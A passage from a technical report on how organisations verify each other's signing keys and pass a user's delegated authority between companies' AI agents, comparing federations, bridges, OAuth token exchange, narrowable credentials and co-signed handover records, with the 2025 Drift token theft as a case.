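C does not have to repeat that first act of trust for every transaction. It can pin A's key, which means storing the key or its digest beside A's name and refusing any other key under that name. Companies replace their keys regularly, so A has to link each new key to the one before. One way is for A to sign a handover statement every time:

σᵢ = Sign(Kᵢ; "A", i + 1, digest of Kᵢ₊₁, digest of σᵢ₋₁)

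C starts from the pinned key K₀, verifies σ₀ and learns K₁, then verifies σ₁ and learns K₂, and so on up to the current key. Each statement contains the digest of the previous one, so nobody can remove one from the middle of the series unnoticed. If A changes its key every week for three years, C processes 156 replacements but confirms A's identity by hand only once. Reece describes the work of first contact as spread over the whole relationship.

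If C accepted an impostor's K₀ as A's, it will wrongly accept every later key in the series too. A thief who copies Kᵢ can sign a different successor, which leaves two histories that both verify, and C cannot tell from the signatures which one A wrote. If A loses Kᵢ, it cannot sign a successor. After a theft or a loss, C needs a new check from outside the series. It also needs one if another company buys A, because different people then control the keys even though the series continues unbroken.

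### Exchanging keys in pairs

Two organisations that already have a contract can give each other their keys directly. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, automates the exchange. An administrator at C enters three values for B: the web address where B publishes its current keys, the method for authenticating that address, and the name of B's trust domain, which is the set of software identities under B's root. C's software then downloads the keys at regular intervals (every five minutes is the recommended default) and passes them to the programs that need them.

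Only B vouches for B's keys here, so whether C can trust them depends on how the three values reached C's administrator. SPIFFE warns that email is generally not protected against tampering or impersonation. AGNTCY, a project that provides a directory of agents, lists as a limitation of one of its SPIFFE set-ups that the first keys must be exchanged manually over a separate channel, which takes coordination. Each trust relationship also runs in only one direction. C may be able to verify B's agents while B cannot yet verify C's, so mutual verification requires setting up each direction separately.

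C must also keep each partner's keys separate. If it pooled them and accepted any signature that matched one, any partner could impersonate any other. For a similar reason, the administrator has to enter B's trust domain name explicitly. If software guessed the name from the web address, and a hosting company let customers publish files under its own address, a customer could pass as the hosting company.

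Bilateral exchange works well for live traffic but leaves weak evidence. In one of SPIFFE's two methods, C authenticates each download with the keys from the previous one, which links successive sets of keys much as handover statements do. However, the downloaded file does not name its trust domain, and the secure connection leaves nothing C could later show an outsider, so two years later C's copy of B's keys is only self-attested. SPIFFE also advises B to remove old keys from the published file once no valid credential depends on them, and C ends the relationship by deleting its copy of B's keys. An auditor would need the old keys and the deleted copy, so C has to archive both.

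SPIFFE allows one organisation to publish another's keys, which lets trust pass through several organisations. It discourages long chains because a breach at one organisation exposes the next. It also recommends that administrators keep logs of their downloads for forensic work.

### A common superior

Membership of a federation can replace the pairwise exchange. In the scheme that Hedberg, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *OpenID Federation 1.1*, set out as a final specification, an authority signs statements about its members, and other members rely on those statements. If A and C both belonged to a travel-industry federation, C would verify A's keys as follows:

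1. C fetches the statement that A has signed about itself, which contains A's keys and names A's superior.
2. C fetches the superior's signed statement about A, which also contains A's keys.
3. If that superior has a superior of its own, C repeats the second step until it reaches a root that it already trusts.
4. C checks every signature and expiry time, then applies any restrictions that the superiors have placed on A.

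C needs A's identifier and the public keys of at least one root above A, but no agreement with A. The scheme deliberately avoids the certificate authorities that browsers trust, partly because some of them have been breached. It establishes that A is a member and which keys A uses. Hedberg and colleagues largely leave out trust in the everyday sense, such as confidence in A's conduct. If no path leads to a root that C accepts, C has to decide for itself what to do.

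This model also gives the auditor more to check. The statements expire quickly (one example in the specification lasts a day), and members replace their keys. The specification therefore lets a member publish a signed list of its former keys, with the date each expired or was revoked and a reason for any revocation. Giuseppe De Marco, who co-wrote the specification, had asked for such a list after an analysis in Italy. He described a service that authenticates a user to an identity provider, then disowns the authorisation after both the service and the federation's root have changed their keys. He suggested making the list mandatory for the root. The final text makes it optional for everyone, so if old evidence matters to a regulator or federation, its rules have to require the list.

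A federation can fail if its operator admits an impostor, or if someone steals a superior's key and signs false statements about the members below it. The approach has nevertheless moved beyond the design stage. *The Infrastructure of Trust*, part of Italy's documentation for its digital identity wallet, specifies version 1.0 for distributing participants' keys, certificates and revocation status.

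### Bridges and policy mapping

A bridge connects organisations that want to keep their own roots. The bridge and each member issue certificates for each other's authorities. C's software starts from the airlines' root, then follows the airlines' certificate for the bridge, the bridge's certificate for B's authority, and B's certificate for its agent. The US government's Federal Bridge links federal agencies' certificate systems with one another and with those of outside organisations.

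Members may differ in how carefully they check identities. One might issue a certificate after an exchange of emails, while another inspects a passport and stores the key in secure hardware. Each certificate can therefore carry a code for the policy its issuer followed, and the bridge's certificates state which codes it treats as equivalent, which is called policy mapping. The Federal Bridge's levels run from "rudimentary" to "high". If B's "gold" corresponds to the bridge's "medium", and the bridge's "medium" corresponds to C's "level 3", C can demand level 3 and accept B's gold certificate. Policy mapping compares how carefully issuers checked identities, but it does not translate other terms, such as "refundable" and "flexible".

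Before admitting a member, the bridge operator normally compares written policies and reviews audits, and it then vouches for the equivalences. Years later, an auditor can retrace the path if somebody has kept the certificates, the revocation lists and the policies as they read at the time. The auditor could not judge from the equivalences alone whether "gold" deserved its rating.

A bridge, like any common hub, reduces the number of arrangements a large group needs. If every pair of n organisations does business, they need n(n − 1)/2 bilateral arrangements without a bridge, or n enrolments with one. Three organisations need three either way, but 50 need 1,225 bilateral arrangements, or 2,450 SPIFFE-style one-way set-ups, compared with 50 enrolments through a bridge. If each of the 50 has only four partners, 100 bilateral arrangements are enough, and the bridge saves much less.

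However, the bridge concentrates trust in one place. Someone who steals B's root key can impersonate only B to the 49 other organisations, while someone who steals the bridge's key can impersonate any of the 50 to any of the other 49, which is 2,450 combinations. Members can limit the damage by restricting which names and policies they accept through the bridge, but they then have to do some of the work that the bridge had saved them.

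Bridges can also extend trust further than anyone intended. Symantec, then a large commercial certificate authority, issued a certificate for the Federal Bridge, and Mozilla later listed this among its complaints about the company. Until July 2016, browser software that followed the link from Symantec to the bridge could accept certificates from the government's network, whose issuers Symantec did not supervise.

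### Government trust lists

In the European Union, governments do part of the vouching. Under the eIDAS regulation, each member state publishes a signed list of the trust services, such as certificate issuers, that its supervisory body has granted "qualified" status. The European Commission publishes a signed list of those lists. Qualified providers undergo an independent audit at least every two years. B can buy a certificate for a qualified electronic seal, a company's equivalent of a signature, and C can check whether the issuer is on a list.

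The lists keep the history of each service's status, so an auditor can check whether the issuer was qualified on the day B applied its seal, even if the issuer has since lost that status. A qualified seal also carries a legal presumption that the data are intact and come from the organisation named, so a party that disputes the seal has to bring evidence against it. None of the technical arrangements above creates this presumption by itself.

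An entry on the list concerns the issuer, though, and doesn't give B permission to spend Ana's money. If an intruder issues false certificates through a listed provider, relying parties will accept them until the provider revokes them or the supervisor changes the entry. An airline that uses an issuer outside the EU may get no presumption.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a preprint about the author's own unfinished system, shows how these instruments could become part of an agent's evidence. The person or company granting authority signs with a key tied to an eIDAS certificate or seal, and the planned design would add qualified timestamps to batches of log entries. The model handles a single authority and leaves permissions from several organisations to future work.

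### Domain names, decentralised identifiers and ledgers

An organisation can publish its keys under its own domain name without joining any shared scheme. *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft by employees of two security vendors, describes how other organisations' software can find those keys. If a credential gives its trust domain as agents.c-air.example, B's software builds a web address from that exact name in a fixed format. It downloads a short description over a connection whose certificate must match the name, confirms that the description repeats the name, and follows a link to the keys. If the lookup fails, the software must not try c-air.example instead, because whoever runs that parent domain could then supply keys for systems they do not operate. Keys that B's administrator has entered by hand always take precedence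 over keys found this way.

B and C don't have to arrange anything beforehand. They rely on the domain name system and browser-trusted certificate authorities, which confirm only who controls the domain. A forger who writes C's domain into a credential gains nothing, because the software fetches the real owner's keys and the forged signature fails. But someone can impersonate every agent under that domain by registering it after C lets it lapse, breaking into C's registrar or obtaining a false certificate. In 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that browsers trusted, to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains.

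The published file contains current keys, and the draft describes no archive of earlier ones, so an auditor depends on copies that relying parties kept. zeroconf-sso's *Issuer Domain Binding* (2026), a draft on a prototype's website, takes a similar approach. It describes its mechanism as intentionally weaker than OpenID Federation and a possible stepping stone to it.

A decentralised identifier is a name that software resolves to a document listing keys. What it proves depends on where that document comes from. Some identifiers point to a file on a website, so they have the weaknesses of domain names. Others are the key itself in another notation. Nobody can substitute a different key for such an identifier, but C learns no more about the owner from it than from the bare key, and the owner can't change the key without changing the name. *AuthZ Sharing for Agents* (2026), another Internet-Draft,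 proposes attaching signed credentials to an agent's published description, so that the agent needs no prior registration. C then has to decide whether to accept the issuer of those credentials as vouching for the agent.

Some organisations may prefer to record keys on a shared ledger, a register that many parties copy and extend under common rules so that no single member can change it unnoticed. They first have to agree on which ledger to accept and who may write to it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, write that a ledger is valuable because it gives organisations a shared state for identities, credentials and permissions, but that it cannot determine by itself whether information is true.

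The ledger therefore gives an auditor a clear history of which key was registered under A's name on a given day and when another replaced it. It does not show whether A made the first entry, and an impostor who registered first would have an equally orderly history. If A loses its key, either nobody can correct the entry or an administrator can. In the second case, every user of the ledger is relying on that administrator as a trust root.

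### Accepting an issuer for a role

All of these methods give C a key and some reason to attach a name to it, but C must still decide which statements to accept from the organisation with that name. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho forbid relying parties from treating the existence of published keys as authorisation to accept credentials. In *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, an individual draft whose first version expired in September 2026, King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026) similarly say that membership does not imply that members trust one another. They require each trust domain to define its roots and also the credentials and levels of assurance it accepts.

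A signed record therefore supports a claim only under three conditions:

1. The signature fits the key.
2. The key belonged to the named organisation when it signed.
3. The person relying on the record accepts that organisation as a source for this kind of claim.

Carter, Latour and Glaude (2023), in *Leveraging DNS in Digital Trust*, a long-expired draft, separated the checks in a similar way, with membership of a trust registry as the last one. Registry membership can stand in for the third condition only if the registry says what its members are competent to state. For Ana's ticket, the auditor might write the third condition down like this:

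| Issuer | Accept as a source for | Do not accept as a source for |
|---|---|---|
| A | The instruction that A received from Ana and the grant it sent to B | The fare rules; what B did with the grant |
| B | The requests that B received and sent | What Ana wanted; whether A's grant covered the ticket |
| C | The fare rules, the price and the time of issue | Whether B had Ana's authority |

Accepting A as a source for Ana's instruction means only that A is the right party to ask. A still has an interest in the answer, and its record is still self-attested.

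OpenID Federation offers a way to publish some of these roles. A trust mark is a signed statement that a member meets a defined set of requirements, such as an industry body's rules for ticket agents. Its issuer can report whether the mark is active, expired or revoked, and the federation's root can list who may issue each type. An empty list permits anyone, rather than no one, to issue that type of mark, so software that looked only for the presence of the mark could accept one that B had issued to itself.

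### Choosing by the consequence of the action

Reece suggests relying less on a first contact when the action has greater consequences, but does not say how to measure them. The price of one purchase is a poor measure, because a false key can authorise many purchases before anyone notices. Suppose C sells B 40 tickets a week and would take a week to detect an impostor. At the trade account's limit of €5,000 a ticket, a false key in B's name could cost €200,000, even if the usual ticket costs €300. Calling B on the number in the contract to confirm the key would cost far less.

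A relying party could proceed in this order:

1. Estimate the greatest loss that a false key could cause before discovery, and whether anyone could reverse it.
2. List the claims on which the decision depends, and name an acceptable source for each.
3. Choose a method of binding that is strong enough for the loss. Where the loss is large, confirm the key's digest over a second channel that the sender of the key does not control. Then pin the key.
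4. Fix the grounds for refusal in advance, such as key data older than a set limit. A replacement that shares no key with the previous set should go to a person. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho let software flag this case, since it may point to a hijacked publication channel.
5. Archive the basis of the decision when making it.

Applied to the flight case, with invented amounts, the procedure gives different answers for different links.

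| Decision | Possible harm from a false key | Sufficient basis |
|---|---|---|
| C answers a fare enquiry in A's name | C reveals a price that it publishes anyway | Keys under A's domain, pinned |
| B books on a grant from A of up to €400 | Several unauthorised bookings before A notices | A common federation, or a contract that names A's keys |
| C sells to B on the trade account | Up to €200,000 in a week | Keys exchanged under the trade contract and confirmed by phone, or a qualified seal |
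| The auditor allocates the loss on the €1,150 ticket | The wrong company pays | Separate evidence for all three roots, as they stood on the day of purchase |

C and A have no contract, so C needs another basis for trusting A's keys if it wants to check Ana's limit. A common federation would be best. Without one, keys under A's domain may be good enough for a narrower purpose. If C already has a sound reason to accept B's order, it can use A's weakly supported grant to refuse tickets above €400, but not to approve any ticket. An attacker with a false key could then block a sale but could not obtain a ticket. This arrangement depends on B forwarding A's grant, so C could require one with every order that an agent places for a customer.

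For each decision that might end in a dispute, the relying party should keep:

- the other organisation's keys exactly as received, with their digest, sequence number and time of download;
- every certificate or signed statement between those keys and the trust root, including the root's own key;
- all handover statements since the pin;
- a note of how the first binding took place, with the name of the person who confirmed it and the channel used;
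- the revocation data consulted, and their age;
- the version of the acceptance rules and any policy mapping then in force;
- a timestamp over the whole set from a party that the relying party does not control.

The timestamp matters most when someone has stolen a key. Suppose that C's signing key was due to expire in June, but C revokes it in April because it was stolen. An auditor finds a record of Ana's sale signed with that key and dated 3 March. The thief, or C itself, could have written it in May with a false date. The auditor can still rely on the signature if an independent timestamp places the record before the theft, but without a timestamp cannot tell when the record was signed.

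An archive made on the day of the sale also can't include later discoveries. OpenID Federation lets an organisation mark an expired key as revoked if it later learns that the key had been compromised. The auditor should therefore check the current list of former keys as well as the archived one. The archived list shows whether C had good reason to accept the key at the time, and the current list may show that the key was already compromised by then. Reece adds that signatures can weaken over a long retention period, particularly if quantum computers become able to forge them, so long-lived archives may need new timestamps made with stronger methods before the old ones fail.

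## Passing authority from one organisation's agent to another's

After C accepts a key as A's, it still needs to receive Ana's limit in a form it can check. An authorisation server at the boundary can swap one credential for another, or the agent that holds a credential can narrow it before passing it on, without asking anyone. The companies can also leave their credentials unchanged and keep a separate signed record of each handover. These methods leave an auditor with very different evidence, as tracing one request from Ana through each of them shows. She wants a refundable return flight for at most €400.

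### Swapping tokens at a server

In OAuth, an authorisation server issues the access tokens that a service accepts. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defines how a program can hand such a server one token and get a different one back. The document is RFC 8693, a finished standard. Suppose A's agent has given B's agent a token that represents Ana, and B's authorisation server accepts it. B's agent needs a token for C, so it sends its server a request with these fields:

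| Field | Content in Ana's case |
|---|---|
| `subject_token` | The token that represents Ana |
| `actor_token` | A token that identifies B's agent |
| `audience` or `resource` | C's booking service |
| `scope` | The permission wanted, such as "book-flight" |

The server checks the tokens, applies its own policy and returns a new token. With plain words in place of the identifiers and numeric times that real tokens use, the contents might be:

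```
{
  "iss": "B's authorisation server",
  "sub": "Ana",
  "aud": "C's booking service",
  "scope": "book-flight",
  "exp": "11:00",
  "act": {
    "sub": "B's agent",
    "act": { "sub": "A's agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field identifies the current actor, and each `act` nested inside it identifies an earlier one. When C decides whether to sell, Jones requires it to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so C may not use the nested field to enforce a rule such as "sell only if the request came through A".

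The restriction is sensible, because B's server wrote the whole list and A signed none of it. The auditor has only B's signed account of who took part. The €400 limit is missing from that account unless B's server included it, and the RFC defines no field for the token that B's agent submitted or for that token's digest.

The record can also omit the agent. If B's agent sends no `actor_token`, the new token identifies only Ana, and C cannot tell that an agent is involved. Jones calls this impersonation. Even when the agent identifies itself, the server can leave it out of the new token.

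The server can also issue a token for a false chain, because the RFC requires it to validate both tokens but not to check that they belong to the same task. An intruder who controlled B's agent could combine Ana's token with an actor token from another customer's job and get a properly signed token for a delegation that never happened. An optional field in Ana's token, `may_act`, can specify who may act for her, but not for which task.

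Several individual Internet-Drafts try to fill these gaps. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the RFC has no interoperable rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain over successive exchanges. They propose six profiles, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to represent delegated actors across OAuth's token types. Ibrahim and Li, of Huawei, raise the more basic objection that a token's contents are fixed when the server issues it, while an agent may come up with actions that nobody listed in advance.

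### Crossing between two authorisation servers

The example so far has not explained why B's server accepted A's token and C accepted B's. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how authority passes from one organisation to another. It is a working-group draft, and version 17 was in the RFC Editor's queue in August 2026, the last stage before publication as a proposed standard. Three of the six authors' employers (Defakto Security, Ping Identity and Okta) sell identity products.

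For the step from A to B, the procedure runs as follows:

1. A's agent finds the address of B's authorisation server.
2. It gives a token to A's own server and asks for a grant addressed to B's server.
3. A's server signs the grant, which identifies Ana as the subject and B's server as the audience. In the draft's example, the grant is valid for 60 seconds.
4. A's agent presents the grant to B's server.
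5. B's server checks A's signature, works out which of its own users the subject is, and issues its own access token.
6. A's agent uses that token at B's service.

B's agent then repeats the procedure with B's and C's servers. The servers in each pair must already trust each other, normally because they have exchanged keys.

Both servers may add, remove or change fields, often for good reason. A user may be "johndoe@a.example" in one company and "doe.john@b.example" in the next. A bank that deals with a payment service may pass on a transaction limit of $10,000 but withhold that the customer has a premium account. The same freedom would let B's server drop the word "refundable". Schwenkschuster and colleagues require servers to verify that the requested permission does not exceed the one in the token presented, but they leave the format of the rewritten fields open, and C sees only the result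 of the check.

The auditor may have two signed grants, one from A to B and one from B to C, if the recipients kept them. The two are linked inside B, where the access token may be just a random-looking string, as in the draft's example. Only B's records can show which incoming grant led to which outgoing one, so if B is the suspect, the auditor must rely on B's own account of the link.

Anyone who has a bearer token can use it, and Flanagan (2026) compares it to cash in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. The alternative is to bind the token to a key, so that the agent must also sign something with the matching private key. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend binding but concede that bearer tokens are still the most common kind. In their method for binding a token across the boundary, A's server confirms that the agent holds a key and writes that key into the grant,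 and B's server copies it into the access token.

### When both companies use the same login provider

Many companies let one identity provider handle their logins. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how to use applications' existing trust in that provider to carry permission from one application to another, in a credential called an ID-JAG. The May 2026 working-group draft expires on 22 November 2026.

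Suppose Ana is travelling for work, and both A and C accept logins from her employer's identity provider. A's agent shows the provider proof that Ana has logged in and asks for an ID-JAG for C. The provider signs one with these required fields:

- `iss`, the identity provider;
- `sub`, the provider's identifier for Ana;
- `aud`, C's authorisation server;
- `client_id`, the identifier under which A's software is registered at C;
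- `jti`, `iat` and `exp`, a unique number and the times of issue and expiry.

C's server verifies the grant and then decides which access token to issue, if any. Ana's identity carries over more reliably than in the general scheme, because one party that both companies trust has identified her. The evidence of what she wanted is weaker, because the grant replaces the step at which she would have approved the access on C's own screen. It proves that she logged in and that the provider's policy allowed the connection, but not that she approved the access. An optional field for structured details could carry terms such as "refundable, at most €400", but someone has to add them.

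A longer chain needs a new grant at each crossing between organisations. Parecki and colleagues forbid reusing an ID-JAG at another company's server, so B cannot take one from A's agent and present it to C. They let an agent submit an actor token but define no rules for processing it, and they warn that a program could pair a valid user token with an unrelated actor token to overstate the actor's authority. Key binding is optional, and the provider might silently ignore an agent's request for it, so the agent should inspect the grant it gets back.

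*Identity Continuation Assertion* (2026), an individual draft from June, extends the scheme to further hops by having a server issue a new ID-JAG at every boundary. It limits credentials that the holder can narrow offline to work inside one organisation, where the user's identifier doesn't change. This keeps a server in control of each crossing but requires a call to that server every time.

### Credentials that the holder can narrow

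The older answer to those calls is a credential that anyone holding it can restrict but nobody can relax. Arnar Birgisson and colleagues, most of them at Google, published one design in 2014 under the name macaroons. It relies on a keyed hash, HMAC, which produces a digest that only someone with the secret key can compute. The issuer starts with a secret K and an identifier, and every condition adds one step:

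s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, conditionᵢ)

The holder passes on the identifier, the conditions and only the last value of s. Suppose A issues a macaroon with the conditions "for Ana", "refundable" and "at most €400", which gives s₃. B's agent adds "direct flights only", computes s₄ from s₃ and sends the result to C. To remove the price limit, B's agent would need s₂, which it cannot compute from s₃. Adding "at most €500" would not raise the limit, because the purchase has to meet every condition.

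C, however, can verify the macaroon only by recomputing the series from K, and anyone who knows K can create macaroons in A's name. A must therefore either share K, which would let C forge A's grants, or verify each macaroon itself when C asks. Macaroons suit a service that checks credentials it issued, but they are a poor fit for an outside auditor, who would need the issuer's secret.

Biscuit, an open-source format that began at the French hosting company Clever Cloud, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The issuer signs a first block of conditions together with a new public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. The holder can use that key to sign a second block, which contains another new public key, and so on. C needs only A's public key to verify the series:

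| Block | Signed with | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A's root key | For Ana; refundable; at most €400; book before 11:00 |
| 1 | The one-time key in block 0 | Direct flights only; at most €380 |

C can compare the €1,150 ticket with both blocks and refuse it without contacting A. If C stores the credential, an auditor with A's archived public key can repeat the check years later. But block 1 doesn't show who added it, since anyone who held the credential could have used the one-time key. To record that B added it, B has to include a signature made with its own key, which the format also supports.

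With SPKI certificates, A would use its key to sign a certificate giving B's key permission to buy refundable tickets up to €400, and B would sign the request to C with its own key. B's signature proves that the presenter holds B's key, while macaroons and Biscuits are bearer credentials unless one of their conditions requires such a proof. An auditor who has the certificates and the signed request can see which key granted each permission and which key received it. But SPKI was not widely adopted, so a company that chose it now would have to persuade its partners to install software for it.

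None of these formats helps if B can still buy through its trade account without presenting the credential.

### A separate record of each handover

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, August 2026) describes how to produce evidence for use after an incident, without changing access credentials. Liu and Yu call the service that hosts an agent and controls its signing key a deployer, so A, B and C are all deployers. An investigator wants to know which deployer released a particular output, and whether the deployers on both sides of each handover (an "edge") agreed to it. Liu and Yu collect separate evidence for each question.

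The first layer covers outputs. When an agent produces a message, the deployer's software, which runs outside the language model, computes the message's digest and signs a record containing the digest. The record also identifies the deployer, the running copy of the agent and the parent record, and includes creation and expiry times, the depth in the chain and a single-use random number. The agent has no access to the signing key and cannot fill in the signed fields. A verifier looks up the deployer's key in a local register, checks the signature, the times and the random number, and recomputes the digest from the message it received.

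In Ana's dispute, this layer would fix the wording of A's request to B and B's request to C. The records don't include a comparison of the two requests, so the auditor still has to obtain and read the messages.

The second layer covers ancestry, and Liu and Yu compare three designs for it. In a linked list, each new record contains the digest of its parent and only the child's deployer signs it. A variant replaces that digest with a Merkle root, a single digest computed over all the earlier records, which allows short proofs about one of them. In the third design, both deployers sign every handover between them. If v_A is A's record and v_B is B's, with its list of signatures left blank, the two companies sign the same text:

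τ = (purpose label, digest of v_A, v_B)

σ = (Sign(K_A; τ), Sign(K_B; τ))

The purpose label prevents anyone from reusing the signature in another protocol. Because τ includes every field of B's record, A's signature applies only to this handover. Liu and Yu call the third design a co-signed DAG (directed acyclic graph, a set of one-way links that never loops back).

The threat model assumes that the deployer's software faithfully signs what the agent releases, that signing keys are secret, that someone controls admission to the key register, and that the verifier works correctly. An attacker may control everything else, including the language models, the tools they call, the network and the documents presented as evidence. With all keys secret, any of the three designs lets a verifier detect an invented parent, a missing middle record, a record moved from another chain or a later change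 to an ancestor. The designs differ once a key is stolen:

| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Linked list or Merkle variant | Co-signed DAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's | Claim that A delegated to B | Accepted | Rejected |
| A's | Change A's record after B has referred to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| One company's | Rewrite a run of that company's own records | Accepted | Accepted |
| A's and B's | Invent a handover from A to B | Accepted | Accepted |

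The first row is the paper's main result. A thief with B's key can copy A's public record, compute its digest and sign a false claim of delegation. The verifier rejects the claim only if it also demands A's signature, which the thief would have to forge. Liu and Yu list three other proposals from 2026 for agent identity or ancestry and find that none requires the parent to co-sign.

Liu and Yu wrote a prototype in Python and fed it 27,000 deliberately damaged chains. It accepted none of them. They present this, correctly, as a test that the program follows its own rules, which says little about attacks that nobody thought to include. They also measured the cost:

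- On a laptop, checking ancestry alone took an average of 24.3 microseconds for the linked list, 72.7 for the Merkle variant and 499.2 for the co-signed DAG, with chains of depth five. These figures leave out the checks on the output records.
- On three small Amazon cloud servers in separate data-centre zones, all 1,000 valid co-signed paths verified. Creating the evidence took 3.651 milliseconds on average and full verification took 5.015.
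- In a live workflow on one machine, a parent found a child agent, the child called a tool, and a small language model wrote the answer. All 30 tasks with co-signed evidence verified. They averaged 813.1 milliseconds, compared with 770.8 for tasks without evidence, and carried 2,096 bytes of it.

Creating and verifying the co-signed evidence took about 28 milliseconds in total, compared with 681 for the language model. This added time is clearly small, but 30 tasks are too few to measure it precisely. The linked list averaged 826.2 milliseconds in the same test, slower than the co-signed design, even though it involves fewer signatures.

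No independent organisations took part in these tests. The timings exclude encrypted connections between the servers, hardware or cloud services that protect keys, and any production authorisation service. The prototype lacks a full procedure for replacing keys, a way for verifiers to share which records have been used, and a way to check the order of a streamed output. It also writes records in a local format that does not fully meet the published standard for producing identical bytes, which matters when two companies' programs have to compute the same digest.

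The co-signed design also requires A to be online when B creates its record. If A refuses or doesn't answer, the delegation fails. In the live test, the parent signed after the child had called its tool and written its answer. If the tool had issued an airline ticket, A's refusal would have blocked the record without undoing the purchase. A deployment that requires A's consent before the agent acts would need an additional signature at that point.

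Liu and Yu leave policy compliance out of scope. Every signature on Ana's chain, including A's consent to the handover, could be valid under their scheme even though the ticket cost €1,150. Their records complement a grant that states the €400 limit, but they cannot replace that grant.

### Services that accept only an API key or a cookie

All three families depend on the receiving company running software that supports them, and many companies don't. Sweeney describes consumers who send agents to shop at eBay, StockX and small online stores, where an agent's only means of access may be the cookie from a logged-in session. He asks for evidence that lasts beyond the session and proves the link to the user. He has a commercial interest in the answer because he is building a product for delegating credentials.

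Kühlewind replied that composing delegation chains was out of scope for the proposed working group on auditing. She added that the group's architecture should also apply to authorisation methods other than OAuth. If the group forms, it may therefore define how to record such a hop but not how to join it to the rest of the chain.

A company can partly work around the problem with a gateway. B could keep C's API key in a program that its agent cannot read, and have that program check Ana's grant before using the key. The gateway would refuse the €1,150 ticket and sign a record of its decision. However, C would still see only B's key, and the auditor would have to rely on B's claim that no other program used it. A record from C, even an order confirmation that repeats a reference number from the grant, would improve the evidence considerably.

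The families compare as follows on the properties that matter at a boundary:

| Property | Exchange at a server | Credential the holder narrows | Co-signed ancestry record |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider can check the narrowing | Only with the tokens from both sides of the exchange and a shared vocabulary | Yes for Biscuit and SPKI; for macaroons, only with the issuer's secret | No, because it records consent to the handover and not its limits |
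| The principal stays the same | A server may rewrite the identifier; ID-JAG uses one provider's identifier for each crossing | Yes, if the first issuer included it | The chain leads back to the first record, which depends on the first deployer |
| No call back to the issuer | No, each crossing needs a server | Yes, except for macaroons between companies | Yes for verification; no for creating the record |
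| The presenter proves it holds a key | Optional | Built into SPKI; an added condition in the others | Both deployers sign, but the record gives no access |
| The hop uses only an API key or cookie | Not covered | Needs a gateway | Can record the caller's side only |

For Ana's purchase, the best combination would be co-signed records of the handovers and a signed grant, in the style of Biscuit or SPKI, that C requires with B's order. The grant would let C refuse the ticket, and the records would later show who had agreed to what. Companies that already run OAuth could get some of these benefits by putting the digest of A's original grant in every later token. B's server would still write that digest, so C and the auditor would need A's grant itself to check it.

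### How long revoked authority survives

Narrowing doesn't help if Ana changes her mind, because a valid grant for €400 remains valid until it expires or someone withdraws it. Suppose every token lasts 60 minutes and nobody checks whether an earlier token has been revoked. A's agent gets the first token at 10:00, and Ana cancels the trip a moment later. The agents can still exchange each token just before it runs out:

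| Token | Latest issue | Latest expiry | Latest expiry if capped at the parent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, held by A's agent | 10:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| Second, held by B's agent | Just before 11:00 | Just before 12:00 | 11:00 |
| Third, used at C | Just before 12:00 | Just before 13:00 | 11:00 |

Without a cap, the cancelled authority can remain usable for up to 180 minutes. In general, if the tokens have lifetimes L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ, the longest delay is L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ. A rule that no token may expire later than its parent reduces this to L₁ (60 minutes here), regardless of the number of hops.

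RFC 8693 describes a token exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. The old token's expiry may influence the new one's, and a particular system may revoke the new token when the old one is revoked, but neither is a general property of the protocol.

For the same reason, checking status at each exchange is not enough. Suppose B's agent obtained the second token at 10:01, and at 10:02 Ana cancels and A revokes the first token. Just before 11:01, B's agent presents the second token, which nobody has revoked, so the server accepts it and issues a third that lasts until almost 12:01. The authority then lasts nearly two hours after it was withdrawn, even though every server checked the token it received. To prevent this, a server would have to check the status of every ancestor of the token, so each token must identify its ancestors and each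 issuer must publish the status of the tokens it issued.

The cap is simpler, and some formats include it already. A Biscuit keeps "book before 11:00" through every later block, and SPKI intersects the validity periods. With exchanged tokens, C cannot verify the cap unless the token includes its parent's expiry time. The cap can also interrupt slow tasks. If B's agent waits 50 minutes for a fare to drop, C's token can last 10 minutes at most, and after that the agents must start again from A.

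A refresh token lets a program obtain new access tokens repeatedly without involving the user. Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise that the second company's server should not issue refresh tokens to the first company's agent, because the agent could use them to keep obtaining access after the user had logged out or lost permission.

### The Drift token theft

An attacker who steals the tokens that one company stores for its customers can reach many organisations, as happened in August 2025. Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat tool that companies put on their websites, held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales and support records. Google's threat intelligence group reported that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from those accounts between 8 and 18 August. Google's investigators said that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.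 Salesloft later said that the intruder had been in its GitHub account between March and June, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens there.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse. Capping each token's expiry at its parent's would not have shortened that period, because a refresh token that works until somebody revokes it has no early expiry to limit the tokens issued from it. Binding the tokens to keys might have stopped the thief if Drift had stored the keys where the thief couldn't reach them.

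Having one service hold so many customers' tokens made the theft worse, but it also let Salesforce cut off all of Drift's connections at once. The other services had to act separately. Google found that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 28 August, Google advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

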